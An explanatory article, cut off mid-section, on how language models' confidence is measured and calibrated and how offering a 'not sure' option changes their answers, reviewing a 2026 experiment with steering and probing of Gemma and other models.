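# Stated confidence and the "not sure" option in language models

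## What are the ways of asking a language model how sure it is?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and it writes a reply by picking one token at a time. Many people now use these models to look up facts. Some of the answers are wrong, and wrong answers read as fluently as correct ones, so it would help to know how likely a given answer is to be correct.

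Researchers can make a language model choose an answer and inspect the token probabilities behind its choice, let it reply "not sure", or ask it for the probability that it is right. These methods often give different results. Researchers have compared stated probabilities with token probabilities since at least 2023, and a 2026 experiment from Google DeepMind compares both with the option to reply "not sure". The numbers can change a good deal with the prompt, so its exact wording matters, as does what the experimenters recorded.

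### One question in five formats

SimpleQA is a set of roughly 4,000 hard factual questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned it into a four-option test and had another model write the wrong options. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the answer marked correct is Sugeno. Here is that question in each of the formats discussed below.

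| Format | What the prompt asks for | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A number from 1 to 4 and nothing else | The number, plus the probability of each of the four numbers |
| Same choices with an abstention option | A number from 1 to 4, or 5 to decline | An answer or an abstention, plus the probability of each of the five numbers |
| Numerical probability | The chance, from 0 to 100, that "Sugeno" is correct | The number the model writes |
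| Ten labelled classes | One phrase, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) up to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0) | The phrase, converted to the middle of its range |
| P(True) | Whether the proposed answer "Sugeno" is (A) true or (B) false | The probability of "(A)", whichever letter comes out |

In a forced choice, a model with no information about the award still has to write a digit, and that digit looks the same as one based on solid knowledge. Any evidence of the model's confidence is in the probabilities.

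The abstention option puts some of the model's doubt into the reply itself. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as refusal to answer and notes that in ordinary conversation it is a matter of degree: a model may say it cannot answer and then guess anyway. Offering "not sure" as a fifth numbered option removes that ambiguity. This option differs from "none of the above", which is a claim about the listed answers and not an admission of ignorance. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option of exam-style questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model (52 billion parameters) picked the new option too rarely. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix the problem. The abstention prompt that Kumaran and colleagues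 used mixed the two ideas, warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one.

The usual reference for stated probabilities is *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Its basic prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The paper also tests asking for the probability in a second turn, after the answer, and asking for several guesses with a probability for each. The prompt made a large difference on science exam questions, where GPT-3.5-turbo's stated probabilities had a calibration error (defined below) of 0.234 when guess and probability came together, 0.340 when the probability came in a second turn, and 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses at once. So "the model's stated confidence" always means its stated confidence under a particular prompt.

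With the ten labelled classes, the model chooses a phrase with a printed probability range instead of giving a number. Kumaran and colleagues asked for this choice in a separate pass, in which the model saw the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and was told not to reason or explain. Because the top class counts as 0.95, the format cannot distinguish 91% from 99.9%. Tian and colleagues used phrases without printed ranges, so they had to work out what probability each phrase stood for. They did this once with a survey of 123 people, and once by checking how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

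To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, first had the model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. As with a stated probability, the model is asked to judge an answer, but the experimenter uses the token probabilities and ignores the text. The method worked poorly without worked examples in the prompt, with P(True) close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples helped, mainly by bringing the values into line with accuracy and less by improving the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own attempts at the same question also helped, at least when the answers were short.

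### Reading confidence off the answer tokens

Just after the prompt's final word, "Answer:", the model has computed a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If the logits of the four digits are z₁ to z₄, then

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₄ / T)],

where T, the temperature, is 1 unless somebody changes it. The probability of the digit the model chose is its token-probability confidence.

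In chat models this number is usually too high. Companies finish training these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to shape what the model writes. Kadavath and colleagues note that this training tends to collapse the probabilities onto whatever earned the most reward. They found that raising the temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on three tests. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the general method, temperature scaling, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and found that this one-parameter correction worked surprisingly well on image and text classifiers.

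For example, if four options have logits of 8, 4, 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98% at T = 1. At T = 4.1, the value Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, it gets 57% and the others get 22%, 13% and 8%. They fitted temperatures of 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 4.9 for Qwen 80B. The order of the options doesn't change with temperature, so the model's answer and accuracy stay the same.

Finding the right T requires questions with known answers, held out from the test. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 of them and chose the T that minimised calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the more common method, which is to choose the T that makes the known answers to the held-out questions most probable.

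All of this requires the answer to be a single token. In free text, the probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), which is why Kadavath and colleagues insisted on showing lettered options. One workaround is to average over the reply. *CalibraRL* (2026) takes the mean probability of all the generated tokens. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the mean log-probability over the answer and finds that it separates right from wrong answers fairly well, even in a model with only a billion parameters. For commercial models whose token probabilities are not available, Tian and colleagues drew ten replies to each question and counted how often the most common answer came up.

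### Calibration and ranking, with ten questions

A confidence measure can be good in two separate ways, and a lot of confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

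ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

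Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy is 0.70 and confidence is 0.90, so its ECE is 0.20. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model B's stated confidence is 99% on its seven right answers and 95% on its three wrong ones. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But its average confidence is 97.8% against an accuracy of 70%, and with ten equal-width bins its ECE is 0.28, worse than A's. (Finer bins that separate 95% from 99% would give 0.29.) Someone comparing ECE alone would choose model A, even though its stated confidence doesn't help identify its three wrong answers.

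Recalibration means adjusting reported confidence using labelled questions. A flexible method is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It can raise, lower or merge neighbouring scores, but it cannot reverse the order of two scores. It changes every 90% from model A to 70%, and it changes model B's 99% to 100% and its 95% to 0%.

| | A as reported | A recalibrated | B as reported | B recalibrated |
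|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 90% | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 90% | 70% | 95% | 0% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0 |

Both models now have a perfect ECE. Model A's confidence now matches its average accuracy, but it is as uninformative as before, because no adjustment can separate answers that all carry the same score. Model B's scores already carried information about which answers were more likely to be right, and recalibration corrected their scale. The last row shows the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it still differs between the two models. In a starker example from Tian and colleagues, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always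 reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

Ten questions are far too few to fit anything, and the zeros come from fitting and testing on the same ten. On real data, recalibration works only if new questions resemble the labelled ones.

The choice of method also matters. Temperature scaling could not have corrected model B's confidence. With four options, the top option's probability is at least 25% at any temperature, so confidence in the three wrong answers could never come near zero. Temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected by it. The ranking is always preserved with two options, but not with four. Suppose that on one question the leading option has one rival 1 logit behind and two others 15 behind, while on another question all three rivals are 2.2 behind. At T = 1 the model gives its answers 73% and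 75%, respectively. At T = 4.1 it gives them 54% and 36%, which reverses their order. The effect on a whole test is probably small, but it isn't guaranteed to be zero.

In the same paper, Gemma 3 27B closely resembles model A. Its ten-class confidence had an ECE of 0.241, which isotonic regression fitted on the separate 1,000 questions cut to 0.018. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.533 both before and after, barely better than chance. For GPT-4o's token probabilities, they give an AUROC of 0.90 beside the fitted temperature in the main text, but 0.746 in the supplementary comparison with stated confidence. Only the second figure is comparable with those for stated confidence.

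ECE values from different papers are not quite comparable because the papers calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The column that Tian and colleagues label "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC.

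Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. If model B answers only when its reported confidence is above 97%, it answers seven questions out of ten, for a coverage of 70%, and gets all seven right. Model A has no such cut-off, because any cut-off either lets all ten of its answers through or blocks them all.

### When is it worth answering?

Where the cut-off should sit depends on what a mistake costs. Say a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, then answering earns on average

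p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is positive, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so t is the break-even threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. Ordinary exams that deduct nothing for a wrong answer have t = 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank.

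*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such thresholds into test instructions. It pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip because a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. Papers on training often fix the penalty instead and derive the threshold from it, which is λ/(1 + λ) for a penalty of λ points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that a model trained on one fixed penalty has learned only one threshold.

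Under the rule at t = 0.75, both models answer all ten questions, because they report confidence above 75% on each one. Both score 7 − 9 = −2, which is worse than the 0 they would get by declining every question. After recalibration, model A's confidence is 70%, below the threshold, so it declines them all and scores 0. Model B answers its seven and scores 7. Recalibration keeps model A from losing points, but only model B can gain points by choosing which questions to answer.

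Chow derived this rule in 1970 for automatic recognition systems that could reject an input they were unsure of. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which an error has a penalty of 1, a correct classification has none, and a rejection has a penalty of c. The system should reject an input whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. This threshold is equivalent to t in the scoring above, where a right answer scores 1/(1 − t) points more than a wrong one and 1 point more than an abstention. The penalty for abstaining is therefore a fraction 1 − t of the penalty for an error, so c = 1 − t and Chow's cut-off of 1 − c equals t. For t = 0.75, c is 0.25.

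Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, as happened with models A and B before recalibration.

Under this rule, whether a model answers or says "not sure" reveals only which side of a threshold its confidence is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the system answers whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. If the prompt sets no penalty for errors, the experimenter doesn't know the threshold either and has to estimate it from many questions.

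Psychologists met this problem earlier, with animals, which cannot state a probability. According to *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, the most common way to study metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge) in animals is to let the animal decline a hard test and take an easier task or a fixed reward instead. Researchers infer metacognition if it selectively declines the hard trials. The design usually also needs forced trials, which the animal cannot decline, as a baseline. An animal that declines at random will do no better on the tests it accepts than on the tests it has to take. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, a third of the tests were forced, and on the rest the monkeys could decline and do a simple touch task for a food pellet. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* recounts an early study in which macaques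 were right more often on the tests they had chosen to take.

Stated confidence also has an animal counterpart. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace let monkeys answer and then touch one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large food reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the low-confidence icon gave a small reward regardless. The break-even chance of being right is the small reward divided by the large one, and above it the high-confidence icon gives more food on average.

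Kumaran and colleagues say this animal work inspired their four-phase experiment, in which language models answered the same questions twice, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Unlike the animals, the models received no food pellets, so any penalty for a wrong answer had to come from the wording of the prompt.

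## What happens to answers and confidence when "not sure" is added?

When a model can decline questions, it gives fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline, it declined more than half of them and got only 69.1% of the rest right.

### The four phases

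The experiment used 1,000 of the four-option SimpleQA questions. The three wrong options in each question differ in how close they are to the right answer. In the question about the Rosenblatt award, Kazuo Tanaka is close, Linus Pauling is further off, and Golden Gate is unrelated to the question.

The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. None of them was trained to reason at length before answering, and the prompts asked for a single number. All except DeepSeek used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek's replies were partly random because its token probabilities were unavailable under greedy decoding.

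In Phase 1 the model had to pick one of four answers and then, in a separate pass, rate its confidence in that answer using the ten labelled classes. Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth choice, "5", for declining to answer. Phase 3 repeated Phase 2 in Gemma while the researchers altered its internal activity. In Phase 4 they told each model how confident it should be before answering. The researchers used Phase 1 confidence to predict what the model did in Phases 2 and 4, because the option to decline could not have influenced that confidence before the model had seen it.

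Along with the new option and the false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, the Phase 2 prompt included an instruction to be very careful and a recommendation to choose "5" whenever no answer looked clearly correct. It also included the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." A "5" could therefore mean that the model was unsure of the answer or that it treated the question as having no correct one. The prompt gave no scores for right answers, errors and abstentions, so it set no break-even threshold. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how much of the declining came from this wording.

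### More right answers lost than wrong ones

In Phase 2, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Compared with the forced choice, the share of right answers fell by 33.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 22.9 points. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses λ points, the option raises the score only when 22.9λ is greater than 33.7, which means an error must lose more than about 1.5 points. This calculation uses net changes in the totals, and some individual answers may have changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

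By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o would have got about 60% of the declined questions right if it had been forced to answer them, compared with 69% of the ones it chose to answer. Declining at random would have left both figures near 64%. So the model tended, but only weakly, to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

The model could have chosen better which questions to decline by using its token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.746 on these 1,000 questions. If the confidence of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give that AUROC, declining the least confident 56.6% of questions would leave an accuracy of about 82% on the rest, well above 69.1%. This estimate is rough, and the shape of the curves is an assumption.

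The other models show the same pattern, though they decline to answer at very different rates. The last two columns of the table are computed from the shares in the columns before them.

| Model | Right when forced | Right with option | Wrong with option | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Error cost above which the option pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
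| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 1.9 |

Kumaran and colleagues print an accuracy of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, but neither figure follows from the shares they report.

They also tested a fifth model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, too few to study why it declined. Their conclusions about what drives declining therefore cover only models that declined more often under this prompt.

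The four models chose "not sure" at rates from 4% to 82% on the same questions with the same prompt, so it is hard to treat a model's rate as a measure of how much it doesn't know. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the four in the forced choice, chose "not sure" most often, and Gemma, the least accurate, chose it least often.

### Which questions does a model decline?

To see what predicts declining, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability:

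P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Confidence here is the rescaled token probability of the answer chosen in Phase 1. With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's fitted values are β₀ = 2.746 and β_C = −4.871. In this fit, the rate at which GPT-4o declines to answer falls gradually as its confidence rises, from 69% at 40% confidence to 16% at 90% confidence.

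The indifference point is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to decline. Kumaran and colleagues put it at 77% for GPT-4o. That number fits the coefficients of their largest regression, which includes several other predictors. The coefficients of the regression that uses only confidence give 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%. The two regressions give different results for the same 1,000 decisions, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

 

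As break-even thresholds, 77% would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points per error, and 56% would suit a penalty of about 1.3 points. The reported indifference points for the other models are 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

A model might also decline for reasons unrelated to confidence, and the researchers tested three. The first was difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. The second was how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia. The third was the question's topic and phrasing, summarised in ten numbers. In GPT-4o, confidence had about nine times the effect of any of these when all the predictors were on a common scale.

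The comparison is less convincing than it seems because the other measures are crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which were then scored as zero, and the ten numbers keep only 23% of the variation in the questions' numerical representations. Confidence also leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty alone, where 0 means a regression does no better than predicting the same rate for every question and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Confidence was the best predictor tested, but a modest one, which is consistent with the small gain in accuracy.

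### Steering Gemma towards and away from declining

A correlation between confidence and declining to answer doesn't show that one causes the other, so Phase 3 tests for causation with activation steering. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token. Activation steering changes those numbers partway through, which can change the reply. This requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4o, so the researchers used Gemma.

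To find a direction that represented confidence, the researchers used a separate set of questions and took cases where Gemma could decline but answered correctly. They ranked these cases by margin, the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of "5". They then picked 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin cases from the ends of the ranking, balanced so that no answer number dominated either group. The steering direction was the average activity of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group. They scaled it to 3% of the usual size of the residual stream, multiplied it by between 0.5 and 2, and added or subtracted it while Gemma worked through 500 questions.

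Without steering, Gemma's abstention rate was about 28%. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers, well before the model computes its final token probabilities.

This is good evidence that activity along the direction affects whether the model declines to answer, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in being right. The high-margin cases had higher average confidence in the best answer (0.64, against 0.29), but they also had a lower average probability of "5" (0.12, against 0.27), because the margin combines the two. A direction that represented little more than "choose option 5" would also show up in this contrast. Using only correct answers keeps differences in accuracy out of the direction, but it doesn't rule out this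 explanation.

Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. They compared two routes:

- Steering might move probability from "5" to the real answers. They measured this as the rise in the best real answer's probability minus the rise in the probability of "5".
- Steering might change the decision rule, so that Gemma declines more or less often at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

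One unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of declining, the scale used in logistic regression, by 0.82 in total. The first route accounted for 0.55 of this (67%) and the second for 0.22 (26%), while the direct effect was 0.32. These add up to more than the total because effects in a logistic regression don't sum exactly. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first route's share slightly, to 71%.

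The 67% is weaker evidence that confidence causes declining than it appears, because much of it follows from the definitions. Under greedy decoding, Gemma declines exactly when "5" has a higher probability than every real answer. The first route is measured from those same probabilities, so it was almost certain to account for a large share of the effect. The Phase 1 results are more informative on this point because they link declining to confidence measured under a different prompt that didn't offer "5".

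### Telling the model how confident to be

In Phase 4, the researchers changed the rule for answering without manipulating the model's internal activity. They prompted the model to rate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that an all-knowing "oracle" model would judge its answer correct. If the rating was above a threshold T, the model was supposed to give its answer. If it was below T, the model was supposed to output "5", which now meant requesting the oracle's advice. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

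Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. In GPT-4o, threshold and Phase 1 confidence had effects of about the same size, and adding confidence to a regression with the threshold alone raised its pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. The fitted regression also gives the instructed threshold at which a model with a given confidence is equally likely to answer and to decline. For GPT-4o, in percentage points, it is

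T₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, its T₅₀ would equal its confidence, measured here by token probability. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's T₅₀ is about 46%, so it declined half of these questions when told to answer if it was more than 46% confident. At 54% confidence, the equation gives a T₅₀ of zero, so GPT-4o would decline half of these questions even when told to answer at any confidence above 0%.

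| Model | Weight on confidence | Constant | T₅₀ at 80% confidence | Rise in T that takes declining from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 | 46 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | 81 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | 109 points |

All four models lean towards declining. Their T₅₀ is below their confidence over the whole range possible for the top one of four options, 25% to 100%. DeepSeek comes closest to the instructed rule on average, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as essentially well calibrated. But it followed the threshold loosely, as the last column, computed from the softness of each fitted curve, shows. At a fixed confidence, the threshold would have to rise by 109 points on a 100-point scale to take DeepSeek from declining 20% of the time to declining 80% of the time.

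The researchers suggest that the bias reflects a tendency to treat errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. It could also come from how confidence was measured. The prompt told the models to compare the threshold with a private, unrecorded rating, but the regression uses rescaled token probabilities. If the private ratings were lower than the token probabilities, the models would look too cautious even when they followed the instruction.

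Each ten-point increase in the threshold made GPT-4o's remaining answers only about 1.1 points more accurate. With the original prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that led Gemma to abstain most at a threshold of 100%, where it declined every question. Gemma's results show how it can respond to a threshold under a prompt selected for that purpose, but not how it responds to thresholds in general.

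Models seem to do worse when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer than when it states the confidence threshold for answering, as the Phase 4 prompt does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty on two sets of very hard questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models kept answering when, by their own confidence, they should have declined, and their average scores fell well below zero. One likely reason is that a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. The questions were also harder, so continuing to answer lost more points.

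### Where the probability for "5" comes from

The probabilities of the permitted answers have to add up to 1, so adding "not sure" as a fifth option must take probability from the other four. This alone lowers the model's apparent confidence in its answer.

At GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1, the logits from the earlier example (8, 4, 2 and 0) give the four options probabilities of 57%, 22%, 13% and 8%. If we add "not sure" as a fifth option with a logit of 9, it gets 42%, and the others fall to 33%, 12%, 8% and 5%. The model now declines to answer, and the probability of its best answer has dropped by 24 points. But the four answers keep their order and their ratios, and dividing each probability by their new total brings back 57%, 22%, 13% and 8%.

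Adding "5" did more than this. Otherwise, the rescaled probabilities would be identical in Phases 1 and 2, and the leading real answer would never change. GPT-4o's Phase 1 answer was still the most probable real answer in 82.0% of Phase 2 trials and 81.6% of Phase 4 trials, so another answer took the lead in nearly one trial in five. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model substantially recomputes its probabilities when the option is present.

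The supplement to the paper measures the change after rescaling, separately for questions that the model answered and questions that it declined:

| | Gemma, answered | Gemma, declined | Qwen, answered | Qwen, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of top confidence between phases | 0.579 | 0.404 | 0.779 | 0.605 |
| Phase 1 answer still leads | 77.5% | 66.9% | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.077 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.196 |

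The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. If the probabilities of four answers change from 57%, 22%, 13% and 8% to 40%, 40%, 12% and 8%, the divergence is roughly 0.08. If they change instead to 29%, 50%, 13% and 8%, which puts the second answer clearly ahead, it is about 0.2. Qwen's average change on declined questions is therefore large enough to change which answer is most likely, even when one answer started well ahead.

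In all four models, the probabilities changed more on declined questions than on answered ones. The researchers take this to mean that a model reassesses the answers more thoroughly when its confidence is low enough that it might decline. That may be right, but the most probable answer can also change more easily when the top answers start with similar probabilities, as they do at low confidence.

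It is also hard to know how much of the change the option itself caused. The Phase 2 prompt added the false warning and the advice to be careful along with "5", and no condition included the warning without the fifth option. Smaller changes to a prompt also affect these probabilities. The researchers report that shuffling the options was enough to change GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence.

Phase 4 shows why it is better to measure confidence before offering the "not sure" option. Across combinations of threshold and Phase 1 confidence, abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and at −0.69 with confidence, so both contributed about equally. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the probability of the top real answer in Phase 4, its correlation with abstention became −0.91 and the threshold's fell to 0.11. This measure predicts abstention more closely because it already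 reflects the model's decision about whether to abstain. A low probability for the best answer may mean only that the model gave the rest to "5".

The researchers also argue that the instructed threshold leaves the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their evidence is indirect. They measured Phase 1 confidence with a prompt that contained no threshold, so a threshold could not have changed it, and they found that this earlier confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold.

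### Stated confidence also predicts declining

After each forced choice, the models had also rated their answers in words. In every model, these ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If models decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, the ratings should also be worse at predicting abstention.

The table gives each measure's AUROC for correctness, then the pseudo-R² for predicting Phase 2 abstention. Every regression controls for difficulty, Wikipedia overlap and question content.

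| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Controls only | With token | With stated | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as token probability in GPT-4o and Qwen, and better in Gemma, where stated confidence was barely above chance at identifying right answers. In all four models, each measure improved the prediction when added to the other. The same held in Phase 4, although stated confidence added very little for DeepSeek. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43.

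Each measure would add something to the other even if both were noisy readings of a single kind of confidence, so this result doesn't prove that a model has two kinds. But if there were only one kind, the measure that tracks correctness less well should be noisier and therefore predict abstention less well. In Gemma, that measure predicts abstention better. This suggests that stated confidence and declining to answer both reflect something that has little to do with being right, possibly a readiness to commit to an answer.

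A robustness check gives similar evidence for two models. It recalibrates the ratings with isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring classes when the higher one isn't more accurate, and so removes distinctions that carry no information about correctness. After recalibration, the amount that stated confidence added to the Phase 2 prediction fell from 0.064 to 0.019 in Gemma and from 0.043 to 0.011 in DeepSeek. Much of what made stated confidence useful for predicting when these models declined was apparently unrelated to accuracy. The contribution grew in GPT-4o and Qwen, so the pattern isn't general.

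### Confidence in Gemma's activity before it answers

The researchers also looked for both kinds of confidence inside Gemma. They recorded its activity in Phase 1 at the colon of "Answer:", the last token before the reply, and trained linear probes on that activity. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity values, fitted to predict some quantity. They tested each probe on questions they had not used to fit it.

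At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variance in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The first result is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the activity at this token. The second is more interesting, because Gemma gave its rating later, in a separate pass. The activity explained 27% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probability explained. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes detected neither kind of confidence.

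Token-probability confidence became easier to decode up to the final layer, where the probe explained 74% of its variance, while stated confidence was easiest to decode around layers 37 to 40 and became harder to decode after that. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. But a probe that uses thousands of activity values has a large advantage over a single number, so it would be odd if either measure had explained more than the activity did.

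The internal activity showed no sign of hidden information about which answers were right. A probe trained on it to detect correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of token-probability confidence. Any information the probe picked up beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

Gemma's internal activity contained other information about whether it would decline. Token-probability confidence predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.68, stated confidence with 0.64, and the two together with 0.72. After the researchers removed what these two measures could explain, the activity still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for difficulty, question content and the full set of answer probabilities barely reduced this. The researchers recorded the activity before Gemma had seen the option to decline, and they don't know what the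 remaining information is.

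## Does the probability a model states change when it may decline?

Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence on five and 60% on the other five, for an average of 75%. If it is then allowed to decline and withholds the five less certain answers, its average on the questions it answers is 90%. The average rises because the 60% answers are no longer counted; its stated confidence on each remaining question is unchanged.

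This selection effect can also improve calibration. Suppose four of the five answers at 90% are right, and one of the five at 60%. Over all ten questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points for half of the answers and 40 points for the other half, so the calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. Over the five answered questions, those at 90%, it is 0.10. An experimenter who looked only at answered questions would see the model become more confident and better calibrated, even though it rates each answer the same as before.

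A shift is real if the model states a different probability for the same answer to the same question when it may decline, such as 45% instead of the 60% it states when it must answer.

### Rating the same answer with and without the option

To tell whether the option to decline changes a model's ratings or only which questions it answers, an experimenter has to compare ratings of the same answer to the same question. Otherwise the model may be rating a different answer the second time. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to decline, GPT-4o's leading answer changed in nearly one trial in five.

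So the experimenter would first collect an answer to every question under forced choice, and then show the model each question with that answer in three separate conversations:

- The model states the probability that the answer is right. The prompt doesn't mention declining.
- The prompt says that the model may withhold the answer. The model states the probability first and then decides.
- The prompt gives the same permission, but the model decides first and then states the probability, even for an answer it has withheld.

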